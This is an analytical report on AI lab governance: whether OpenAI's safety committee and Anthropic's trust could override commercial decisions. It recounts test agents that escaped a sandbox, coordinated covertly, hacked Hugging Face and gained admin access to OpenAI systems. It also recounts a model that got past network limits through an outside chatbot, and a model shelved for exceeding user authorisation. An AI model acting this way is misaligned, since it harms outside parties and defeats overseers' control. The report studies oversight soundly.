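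Not For Private Gain compares OpenAI's current structure with the one it adopted in 2019. The nonprofit no longer directs the company itself, the mission comes first only in safety and security decisions, and OpenAI has dropped its commitment to let the nonprofit govern AGI. The group calls the result contrary to the charity's mission but a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. Both judgements are reasonable, since the first measures the result against the 2019 structure and the second against the December 2024 plan.

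The nonprofit has lost less power over safety emergencies than over the mission as a whole. Its board doesn't need control over pricing or hiring to stop a dangerous launch, and it now has a written power to halt releases, which the 2023 directors could only have derived from their general authority. The Foundation is worse off when the danger comes from a decision that nobody has labelled a safety decision, such as a deal that commits the company to a launch date. The old board could have forbidden such a deal, but the new one has to show that it falls within the remit of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) or replace the company's directors.

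### The planned stock listing

Altman said in October 2025 that a stock market listing was "the most likely path" for OpenAI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The company confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), but then postponed the listing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has since said he thinks the company will be ready in 2027 (Sostav, *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, a Russian report relaying Reuters).

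None of this has changed the Foundation's rights yet. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation still held its Class N stock and that OpenAI Group hadn't amended its certificate of incorporation since the restructuring. OpenAI hadn't confirmed that the Class N powers or the SSC's contractual rights would remain in force after a stock market listing.

The Foundation can insist that its Class N rights survive a public listing. If new shares could vote in the election of directors, or if the listing required changes that disproportionately harmed the Class N holder, the company would generally need the Foundation's written approval under paragraph 7. The company would also have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice of any material reduction in the Class N rights. Selling ordinary shares to the public might trigger neither rule, but it would reduce the Foundation's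 percentage stake and therefore its ability to block the removal of directors.

A listing could also answer some of the open questions, because companies that go public in the United States normally have to publish their certificate of incorporation, bylaws and material contracts. Those filings may include the SSC's approval contract, which the public has not yet seen.

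## How has OpenAI's safety committee used its powers?

The best evidence comes from Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the SSC. He testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said that it had asked for information or more data before its final review "many other times", that this had also delayed models, and that there had been no pushback. Not for Private Gain quoted him in its September 2026 review of how well OpenAI was keeping to the restructuring agreements.

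Before the trial, the public didn't know whether the SSC had ever held anything up. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* reported in 2024 that it had reviewed o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model, before the launch. Kolter told an interviewer in November 2025 that the committee could request delays. But he wouldn't say whether it had ever had to halt or change a release, because its proceedings are confidential, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*

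### What the two requests show

Kolter's testimony, including what he said about the requests for data, is good evidence that the committee doesn't simply approve whatever it receives.

But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Kolter could have been describing a two-day delay to a minor model while engineers finished a report, which would cost almost nothing, or a two-month delay to the main product, which could send customers to a rival. The requests may also date from before October 2025, when the restructuring agreements put the committee's powers in writing.

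"No pushback" is also hard to interpret. Managers may have wanted more time anyway, in which case the committee's power made no difference. They may have wanted to launch but agreed to wait because they knew the committee could insist, in which case the power worked as intended. Or the committee may have asked only for things it expected managers to accept.

### Warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

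In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The models worked as agents, with many copies each pursuing a task without a person directing every step. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, mainly to look for answers to the test. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages they weren't supposed to be able to send, and around 700 took part in the attack.

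The company had several chances to stop this earlier. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but 27 June and 7 July come from Not for Private Gain.

- *12 May.* An agent leaves a message for other agents during training, although they are supposed to work separately.
- *Late May.* Agents reach the internet. A team at OpenAI notices this and some of the messages.
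- *27 June.* Staff link suspicious activity to the cyber test but advise that stopping it "was not required".
- *4 July.* The agents' activity crashes an internal server. OpenAI opens a security incident the next day and makes repairs.
- *7 July.* The cyber tests resume. By 8 July the agents are back on the internet.
- *11 to 13 July.* The agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- *16 July.* Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked.
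- *19 July.* A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests.
- *20 July.* OpenAI works out that its own agents attacked Hugging Face. It tells the public on 21 July.

OpenAI did not understand what the agents had done until nearly eight weeks after they first accessed the internet without authorisation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

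Stopping the test on 27 June would have disrupted OpenAI's business less than most overrides would. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no customer was waiting for it. Some researchers would have lost time, and the company would have learned less about its models' abilities for a few weeks. It's therefore hard to blame the decision to continue entirely on profit. The staff seem to have misjudged the danger, partly because they didn't have all the facts. OpenAI accepts that the leaders who handled the July security incident didn't know about the message board, which another team had seen in May. The company also wasn't running its usual monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests.

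### What the committee was told

No public record shows that the SSC heard about any of this before 20 July. Not for Private Gain doesn't establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes or whether the committee had any part in the decision to resume testing. The committee probably didn't know how serious the problem was, since the company's security leaders didn't. Kolter may have heard that a server had crashed and engineers had fixed it, which would have given him little reason for alarm.

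There is slightly more evidence about the committee's role after the breach. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from" the SSC and regularly briefing the committee on new controls and their impact. A week later it promised to go over the completed review with the committee. These statements suggest managers chose the controls and then reported them to the committee. The committee may have demanded tougher ones in private, but OpenAI hasn't said so.

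The breach also exposed a weakness in relying on reviews before release. A committee that gets involved when a model is nearly ready for customers won't examine a prototype that no customer will use. The SSC's remit also covers model development, so it could require managers to report every case in which an agent gets past its restrictions. Under such a rule, the committee would have learned of the events of late May six weeks before the attack, even if nobody at the company had yet seen their significance. Whether the SSC had such a rule isn't public.

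It is reasonable to expect part-time directors to know that models under test have reached the internet without permission, and to ask whether testing should continue, but not to spot an odd message in a training run. The breach was therefore mainly a failure of the first two steps of an override, learning of the danger and judging it correctly. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the committee never reached a vote.

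### The August pause

After the breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let work resume case by case. On 7 August it determined that Astra, its next major model, might have a critical level of cyber ability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and that tougher security had caused significant costs and delays. That run resumed on 28 August.

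On the public evidence, management itself chose to pause training in August. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers would have to wait "as long as it takes" to bring the training runs up to the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Neither that article nor The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* mentions an order from the SSC.

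### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the critical level, the first of its models to do so. It began rolling the model out to selected customers two days later, AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

The release of Astra was probably the year's most important decision for judging whether the SSC would override the company. Astra was a flagship product with dangerous abilities, and OpenAI's models had broken into another company less than two months before. The SSC evidently didn't stop the release, but there is no public account of whether its members approved it, asked for more safeguards first or disagreed among themselves. Letting Astra go ahead could have been sound if the safeguards were good enough, but without the committee's reasons, outsiders can't tell whether any approval was careful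 or reluctant.

### The September pause

On 20 September a model in training found another way past its network restrictions. OpenAI had given it a search task without internet access, and when its searches failed, it contacted an outside chatbot and asked for help. An automatic shutdown didn't work. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after receiving the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that it expected teams to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes.

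The company stopped that run and then "decided to pause all other training", along with tests and tool use, for its most capable models. It said it would not resume until it had confirmed the fix and attacked its own system to look for further gaps. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, says the pause lasted 11 days, so training probably resumed in early October. Again, the company and its chief executive gave the public explanation without mentioning a decision by the SSC.

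IT之家 also reports that OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This could matter a good deal to the fifth step of an override, because the company could obey an order to stop training almost at once. But the SSC would still need someone with access to the controls to carry out its order.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

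On 28 September OpenAI said it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised, or for telling them what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Jain sees a trade-off, because a model that stops at every obstacle is lazy, while one that never stops may exceed its permission. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

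NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. This reflects well on the company's culture, because employees reported a problem and managers postponed a launch. But it isn't evidence that the SSC overrode management, since nobody has reported that management wanted to release the model and the SSC refused.

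OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) supports this reading. It describes the training pauses and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as part of how the company paces its work, and says the company's determinations "may be" reviewed by an internal advisory group and overseen by the SSC. That wording leaves open who chooses which decisions the committee sees. If managers choose, the committee will have trouble overruling decisions that managers would rather keep from it.

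The SSC deserves more credit if managers held back GPT-6.1 Astra because they expected the committee to block it, or if they consulted the committee privately before each pause. Both are plausible, but by then OpenAI also had business reasons to be careful, whether or not the nonprofit required it. Its agents had attacked another company, officials were investigating, and a second attack could have been ruinous for a company that hoped to sell shares to the public.

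### Part-time directors without a staff

The SSC had four members in late 2025, all part-time directors. California says in its November 2026 lawsuit that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Even if most of those cases were minor, a few people with other jobs would struggle to read the reports, let alone question the engineers.

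Not for Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists the appointments the nonprofit announced in March: heads of life sciences, AI resilience and philanthropy, a chief financial officer and a director of operations. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, helped found OpenAI and understands its models, but his job is to fund work on risks such as AI-enabled biological threats. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the nonprofit was also looking for an executive director to oversee its grants. Not for Private Gain found that it still hadn't filled the post in September.

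Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, similarly described the nonprofit in court as a "grantmaking organization". When asked whether it had staff working on AI safety research, he answered that the company was "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety".

Taylor had a point, because the people who build a model have to do most of the work of making it safe. He was also answering a question about research, not about the nonprofit's powers. But the attorneys general allowed the restructuring partly because the nonprofit would supervise the company's safety decisions, so it would be worrying if its board chair thought of it mainly as a source of grants.

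The nonprofit can borrow the company's staff, which could work well for repeating a test. It would work less well for arguing against a launch, because the borrowed engineer would go back to working for the managers who wanted to launch. Two or three permanent technical staff who answered only to Kolter would cost very little by OpenAI's standards, so the SSC has no good financial reason to go without them.

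Staff turnover makes this more urgent. OpenAI's previous head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI Report Card, a critics' website, lists four safety teams that the company has dissolved over about two years, including its preparedness team. Some of that work may have moved to other teams, but when a team is dissolved, the committee may lose the people who knew what to warn it about.

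### The directors' other interests

Not for Private Gain found that six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- Sam Altman has invested in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds customer service chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
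- David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, run the financial companies Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers.

OpenAI Report Card reports that Altman and D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. It puts Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI at more than $2 billion in total.

Some of these ties matter more than others in an emergency. A bank that uses ChatGPT loses little from a month's delay to the next model but could lose a lot if a dangerous one attacks its systems. So the customers' chief executives might be quite willing to support a delay. A shareholder in one of OpenAI's suppliers has more reason to want OpenAI to keep growing. Altman has the largest conflict, but he left the SSC in 2024.

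The committee looks more independent than the full board. Of its four members in 2024, only D'Angelo is on Not for Private Gain's list. The others were Kolter, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. But the committee needs the support of the rest of the board if the company resists. The restructuring agreements also let the company's board decide whether its directors' outside interests compromise their independence. Not for Private Gain therefore rated the requirement for a majority of independent directors as "potentially noncompliant", while accepting that OpenAI passes if the only test is whether a director works for the company.

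### A safety policy that fell behind the models

The Preparedness Framework should make the SSC's work easier, much as a stopping rule helps the monitoring board of a clinical trial. But such a rule has to specify what happens when results cross the threshold, and OpenAI hadn't finished writing that part of the framework.

OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. The document predates the restructuring, so it doesn't reflect the split between the nonprofit and the company or the SSC's power to require safety measures. It also contains no detailed safeguards for a model at the critical level. OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. Not for Private Gain argues that OpenAI therefore had to improvise its protections for Astra, which included isolated test environments and extra monitoring.

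The SSC had to judge safeguards that managers were designing while they prepared the launch. A standard set the year before would have been easier to enforce, because managers couldn't have adjusted it to fit what they had ready. Improvised safeguards can still be good, and OpenAI's engineers knew much more about Astra in August 2026 than they could have known in 2025. OpenAI said that month that it was rewriting the framework.

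In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and European rules. It mostly covers models that OpenAI makes available outside the company, and it omits the older policy's commitment to stop development when a model reaches the critical level. The California law holds companies to their own published frameworks, so the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of this weaker policy.

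*Not for Private Gain* argues that this casts serious doubt on whether OpenAI is still committed to the older policy. That may go too far, since OpenAI paused Astra work in August under that policy. But the commitments most useful in an emergency now depend more on the SSC, because the state can't fine OpenAI for dropping a commitment that isn't in the newer framework.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

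On 9 September the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its board and to the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He stressed that these numbers are his own beliefs and don't come from a precise model.

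He gave two main reasons for worrying. The first is that AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research, perhaps within months and perhaps in several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which could make the next improvement faster. He thinks the following six months could bring more progress than almost the whole past decade. The second is that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He wrote that recent incidents suggest this danger is more than theoretical.

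Christiano doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", and he offered his expertise to the SSC. He said joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

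The appointment probably improves the committee's chances at the second step. Christiano can question a technical summary himself, and he won't need much persuading that a model could be dangerous. He thinks a full solution needs national and international coordination, but that companies can do a lot on their own in the meantime, "including slowing development as necessary". That makes him less likely to accept the argument that a halt is pointless because a rival will carry on.

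Christiano has only one vote, though. His arrival brought the nonprofit's board to 11 members, nine of whom still sit on the company's board. If the nonprofit's board decides by simple majority, it takes six votes to replace the company's directors. With Christiano's support, Kolter needs four of the nine directors who serve on both boards, down from five before September.

### Does he count as the second independent director?

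The restructuring agreements required that, within a year, at least one director besides the SSC's chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. Not for Private Gain's review listed this requirement as not yet met. OpenAI Report Card counts Christiano's appointment as meeting it about six weeks before the deadline, but suggests that the appointment looked like a public relations move during the uproar over safety.

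California's text is somewhat ambiguous because it refers to a "current" director. That could mean someone who was already on the board when OpenAI signed the agreement in October 2025, or anyone who is a director when the year is up. Under the first, stricter reading, one of the directors with two seats would have to give up the company seat, and Christiano wouldn't count.

The looser reading seems better, because the rule is meant to add another director with no loyalty to the company's board. A newcomer who never sat on that board serves this purpose at least as well as someone who has just left it. The choice also makes little difference to how much the two boards overlap. With Christiano, nine of 11 directors (82%) serve on both. If an existing director had given up a company seat and Christiano hadn't joined, it would have been eight of ten (80%). A stricter attorney general could still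 insist on the literal wording, but the more important complaint is that the agreements required only two such directors.

### OpenAI's answers to its critics

OpenAI's main defence is that it has responded to the breach openly and at considerable cost. After California sued the company and the Foundation on 16 November, spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to OpenAI's detailed technical report, the independent investigation it had allowed and its stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

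Both points have some merit. OpenAI published many embarrassing details, including warning signs its staff had missed, and gave up weeks of training. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Not for Private Gain replies that those cases resulted from mistakes in setting up the tests, while OpenAI's agents defeated the barriers meant to contain them and coordinated on a large scale. OpenAI's staff had also seen early signs of the problem and failed to fix it.

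Neither of Pusateri's points shows what the SSC did. The restructuring agreements require OpenAI to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which gave it an opportunity to explain. The first was due around late October 2026, but none appears to have come out by mid-November. Not for Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the first report to describe the committee's part in the Hugging Face case and each time the committee had delayed a model.

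Much of OpenAI's compliance is impossible to check without such a report. In September, Not for Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments and rated five as "compliant" and eight as "presumed compliant", which mostly meant that it had seen no sign of a violation. It rated the commitment on the SSC's power to require safety measures as "compliant" based on Kolter's testimony. It rated three commitments as "potentially noncompliant", including the rule that the company's directors consider only the mission on safety matters. The group based its rating of that rule largely on the Hugging Face breach. This is rather weak evidence, because directors can fail to prevent an accident without having considered profit.

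In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that evaluate AI systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get access to unreleased models, training data and engineers, and that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This could give the SSC the technical help it lacks, provided the evaluators can warn Kolter directly rather than through management.

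## Could Anthropic's trust override the company's commercial interests?

Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't order the company to hold back a model. The trust elects and removes most of the directors, so it can stop a model only through directors who are willing to do so.

The trust now has to do this in a listed company. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The trust kept its power over the board in the listing, but the founders gained a controlling vote on most other questions.

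### Who the trustees are and what they can do

The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023 after a year-long search, and the trustees elect their successors to one-year terms. Anthropic's 2023 announcement doesn't mention whether the company pays the trustees.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the four trustees in office in late October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who joined that month. The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, was not among the four.

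Shah is the only original trustee left. Paul Christiano, another original trustee, is now on OpenAI's safety committee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current membership supports his view, although Stubbs also advises the government on technical questions of national security. Trustees don't need to be AI researchers to choose sensible directors, but if the directors they chose and the chief executive disagree about a dangerous model, the trustees have to decide who is right.

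The trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits and never expires. The trust was originally meant to elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It apparently gained a majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as its fourth director on a board of seven. Jay Kreps left the board in May, so it apparently then had three directors chosen by the trust and three others.

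Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, gives the trust's directors a majority of the board's authorised members, so the trust has a majority in practice only if it keeps its seats filled. With one of its four seats empty, a vote could tie three to three, and the board would not order anything.

The Class T share also entitles the trust to notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business, but this notice doesn't give the trust the power to block them. A bad test result might not require notice. The trustees might still hear about it from the directors they elected, if management had told those directors.

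None of this gives the trustees a direct say over a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the registration statement explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss the chief executive themselves either.

### Why Anthropic chose this design

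Anthropic based its case for the trust on externalities, which are costs or benefits to people outside a transaction. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the public can't. Anthropic thought AI could impose such costs on an enormous scale before the law adapted. Its status as a public benefit corporation allowed directors to consider the public's interests, but didn't make them accountable to anyone who represented the public. The trust was supposed to provide that accountability as "a different kind of stockholder".

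Anthropic expected the trust to stay out of ordinary commercial decisions and concentrate on extreme events. For example, the trust could give the company's leaders a reason to test future models carefully instead of trying to be first to market. It can do this by electing careful directors a year in advance. The design is much less useful if those directors side with management in a crisis, because the trustees then have only days to replace them.

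Anthropic also called the trust an experiment and didn't want to be stuck with a bad design. Most changes would need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But under a "failsafe", a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. In the charter before the listing, one route required 75% of the voting power at first and 85% later.

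It is reasonable for stockholders to have some way to overrule the trust, since trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise run the company badly for decades. But investors could use the same power to avoid an expensive safety order. In 2024 critics argued that the trust might be powerless, partly because Anthropic hadn't published the conditions under which stockholders could overrule it.

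The enforcement rules also favour people with a financial stake in the company. The trust is a purpose trust, so it serves an aim and has no named beneficiaries who could sue. Its agreement allows enforcement by Anthropic and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. If the trustees neglected public safety, most of those entitled to sue them would have profited from the neglect.

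### The founders' controlling share

Anthropic's leaders had no extra voting power before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. They now have 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, through one Class F share held by Founder LLC. The share carries no right to profits, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each but together never more than 49.9% of the total. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N shares, which have no vote unless the law requires one.

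Founder LLC has seven members, all co-founders, and each has one vote on how to use the share (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). Any four therefore control the whole 50.1% (Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, would need only two of the other five to form a majority.

The founders can't use the Class F share to elect or remove the trust's four directors. They do elect the other three, so the trust and the founders choose the entire board between them. This largely answers the fear that Amazon, Google or other outside investors could disarm the trust, because outsiders can't assemble even half the votes without the founders. If the listed company kept the 85% threshold and counted the Class F share towards it, the founders would also need

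(85 − 50.1) / 49.9 ≈ 70%

of the Class A votes.

Anthropic says the founders should have this power because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Their record gives this claim some support. The founders left OpenAI in 2020, have at times differed from other companies on safety, and have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. If the founders and the trust agree to withdraw a model, investors can complain and sell their shares, but they can't vote in a board that will bring the model back.

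However, the trustees' most likely opponent in an emergency is the chief executive rather than an investor. The Class F share also protects him from investors, and stockholders can't vote him off the board unless at least some of his co-founders turn against him. Nasdaq's rules for controlled companies also let Anthropic put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominating and governance committee, which would normally consist of independent directors.

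The founders could also disagree among themselves. If no majority of them agrees, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Seven founders voting yes or no would always produce a majority, but if one left, the remaining six could split three to three. Public investors would then decide the outcome, even in a vote on whether to re-elect a director who had supported a costly pause.

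The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says the board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. This makes a hostile takeover harder, but it could also slow the trust down. Delaware law lets stockholders remove directors from a staggered board only for cause, such as misconduct, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. If the trust can still remove its directors without cause, it would have the most power in the company, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic at that point.

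Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone not bound by its mission gets hold of the Class T stock. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but a determined new owner could probably find directors who would balance that purpose against profit the way the owner wanted.

### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the trust could override the company's commercial interests. Employees other than the co-founders are to receive Class E shares, which carry votes but no right to profits. The statement's cover is less specific, describing Class E shares as voting only on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI calls "specified protections".

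Both descriptions are consistent with a new version of the failsafe, in which employees must agree before the founders can change the trust's powers. But neither confirms Mowshowitz's claim, and "overrule" could mean several things. If it means the founders can abolish the trust, they might hesitate to take such a drastic step in public. A power to reverse the trust's choice of directors would be much easier to use in the middle of a dispute.

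If he is right, the listing has partly confirmed the 2024 criticism. Somebody can still defeat the trust without its consent, but now it is the company's insiders rather than its investors. Anthropic's employees could help the founders do this without threatening to leave, which OpenAI's employees had to do in 2023.

The employees' vote might also protect the trust, because the founders would have to persuade people who may know about the danger themselves. An engineer who had seen a model break out of a test environment could vote to keep the trustees who wanted it shut down. But the chief executive can address the entire staff within an hour, which part-time trustees usually can't do. A long pause would also make the employees' shares less valuable, so the trustees would be unwise to count on their support.

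### If the trustees want a model withdrawn

Suppose Anthropic has been selling a model for a month when the trustees learn that criminals can use it to switch off alarms at chemical plants. Dario Amodei thinks a filter will solve the problem and refuses to withdraw the model. If all four of the trust's directors disagree with him, they can order the withdrawal by four votes to three, possibly on the same day.

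The trust has no votes to spare, however. If one of its four directors prefers the filter, the order fails by three votes to four. The trustees then have to change the board, and events might go like this:

| Decision | Who decides | Votes needed | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the board to withdraw the model | Trustees | 3 of 4 | Monday |
| Order the withdrawal (fails, three to four) | Directors | 4 of 7 | Tuesday |
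| Remove the director who preferred the filter | Trustees | 3 of 4 | Wednesday |
| Elect a replacement | Trustees | 3 of 4 | Wednesday |
| Order the withdrawal again | Directors | 4 of 7 | Friday |
| Dismiss the chief executive, who still refuses, and appoint another | Directors | 4 of 7 | Saturday |
| Take the model offline | Staff | None | Sunday |

That makes six votes in two bodies over about a week, and criminals could use the model throughout. The dates are rough guesses that assume the trustees decide by simple majority and have a replacement director ready. Without a replacement ready, Wednesday's election could take weeks. Anthropic took a year to find its first trustees, and finding a director who understands AI and is willing to join a fight against the chief executive could also be slow.

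The threat of removal might save most of that week. A director who knows that the trustees can replace her on Wednesday may vote with them on Tuesday. But she might think that the filter is good enough and that the trustees don't understand the problem. Directors with distinguished careers elsewhere can lose a board seat without much harm, which makes them independent of the trustees as well as of management.

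Even on Sunday, the trustees couldn't be sure the withdrawal would last. If the founders and employees can overrule them, Amodei would need the support of three other founders and enough of the staff. Delaware requires at least ten days' notice for a stockholders' meeting, so the withdrawal would probably take effect first, unless the charter lets the founders and employees act without a meeting. They could still reverse it later, and the trustees would know this on Monday, when they had to decide whether to begin.

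### What the trust has done so far

The trust's known decisions are mainly appointments of directors and new trustees. There is no public record of it removing a director or forcing Anthropic to delay a model. That could mean that management has never proposed anything the trustees strongly opposed, or that the trustees have been reluctant to act.

Anthropic changed an important safety promise in February 2026. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied more powerful models to stricter safeguards. If the safeguards fell behind, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", as quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. According to the same essay, employees told a longtime critic more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to a mast, as Ulysses was tied so that he couldn't steer towards the sirens.

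The new version, which took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise to pause even if competitors didn't. Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. This may be sensible if a rival would carry on anyway. But the old policy gave the trustees a rule they could hold management to. They would now have to argue about how far ahead Anthropic is, which management can judge much better than they can.

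The trust's role in this change isn't public. The 2024 version of the policy said the board was supposed to consult the trust before amending the policy, so the trustees presumably gave an opinion. They could advise against the change but not block it, and the directors they had appointed apparently didn't become a majority of the board until April.

After disclosing in late July that its models had broken into three outside organisations, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. This suggests that its managers will accept some disruption to their work after an accident. But nobody has reported that the trustees or their directors demanded the pauses, or that management had wanted to carry on, so the pauses are no better evidence of an override than OpenAI's were.

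On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make sure its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", he wrote in a public message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This sounds stronger than the February policy and is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, in which Anthropic accepts outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. The message doesn't amend the policy, and the trustees can enforce the promise only by changing the board.

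### What a pause would cost Anthropic now

Anthropic could afford a short halt. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received about $79 billion more from the listing. It could pay its bills even if it withdrew every product for a month, far more than most emergencies would require. This supports Amodei's argument that the money makes it easier to do the right thing.

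A long halt would be harder for the trust to impose. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, of which about $70 billion falls due within a year. The total is around 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company has to grow very quickly to pay for what it has ordered. Managers could reasonably tell the trustees that a three-month pause in training would threaten that growth, and the trustees would find that claim difficult to check.

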